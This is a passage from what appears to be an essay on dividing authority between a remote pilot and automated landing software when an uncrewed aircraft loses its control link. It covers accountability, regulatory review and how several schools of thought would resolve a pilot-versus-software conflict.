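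Adding up probabilities in this way treats a worker and a resident alike. The workers are there because the airport told them that no aircraft would land, while the residents had no part in the flight. Whether to treat them alike is a decision to reserve for people, who have to make it before take-off. As with the weights in NASA's software, the regulator should decide how heavily harm to people counts, in this case after hearing from the airport and the town. The operator can set the value of its aircraft and cargo, up to a limit. Landing on a closed runway also breaks a rule, so the regulator would have to approve the exception beforehand.

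If someone is hurt, the operator and the manufacturer would be accountable, much as in the delivery drone case. Because the remote pilot could not alter the landing, she is accountable only for what she could affect, such as how she used the minute between the oil warning and the loss of the link, and whether she telephoned the airport.

The operator and regulator should review the allocation after the flight, whether or not anyone was hurt. They should also review it if links fail more often than expected, if the town grows, or if the software changes. The FAA asks designers and operators to monitor ordinary operations for conditions the designers did not foresee. This monitoring could reveal some of these problems before an emergency does.

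### How the four views would fill it in

The four views differ mostly over what should happen before the link fails and what should happen if it comes back.

Those who want a human pilot to have the final say would try to keep the link to the aircraft from failing, for example by requiring a second, independent link. They would have the pilot choose the lost-link plan for each flight and return the decision to her as soon as she could communicate with the aircraft again. Some would not allow the aircraft to fly over a town without a pilot on board.

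The allocation described above is closest to Inagaki and Sheridan's view, in which the pilot decides while she can and the machine acts when she is late. They could extend the allocation to cases where the link works, so that the software would choose if the pilot had chosen nothing by the last turning point.

Van Dijk would leave the choice to the software from the start, so losing the link would change little. Wisk would let a person on the ground direct the aircraft to a runway, but not fly the approach. A company that wanted no pilot to override the aircraft could plan its routes so that an empty landing site was always within reach, but flights would be longer and some places would have no service.

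Pritchett and others who favour teams would concentrate on who knows what. The airport could send runway conditions directly to the aircraft as well as to the pilot. The operator would require the pilot to phone the airport during a lost link, and would have her practise it.

Suppose now that the link returns after 70 seconds, with 20 seconds left to turn back. The software has selected the open runway, and the pilot orders the aircraft to the closed one. A defender of pilots would follow her order. Inagaki and Sheridan's approach would favour the software if tests showed that pilots choose badly with so little time. Wisk might accept her order, since it concerns where the aircraft goes, while van Dijk probably would not. Supporters of teams would want to know whether she had spoken to the airport. If she had, she would not need the usual 40 seconds to understand the situation, and she might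 know that the closed runway was empty.

A designer could let her send that fact instead of an order. The software would then lower its estimate of the risk at the closed runway to almost zero and turn back. The aircraft would do what she wanted without a dispute over whose command prevailed. A defender of pilots could still object that she had given the software information without being in command of the aircraft.
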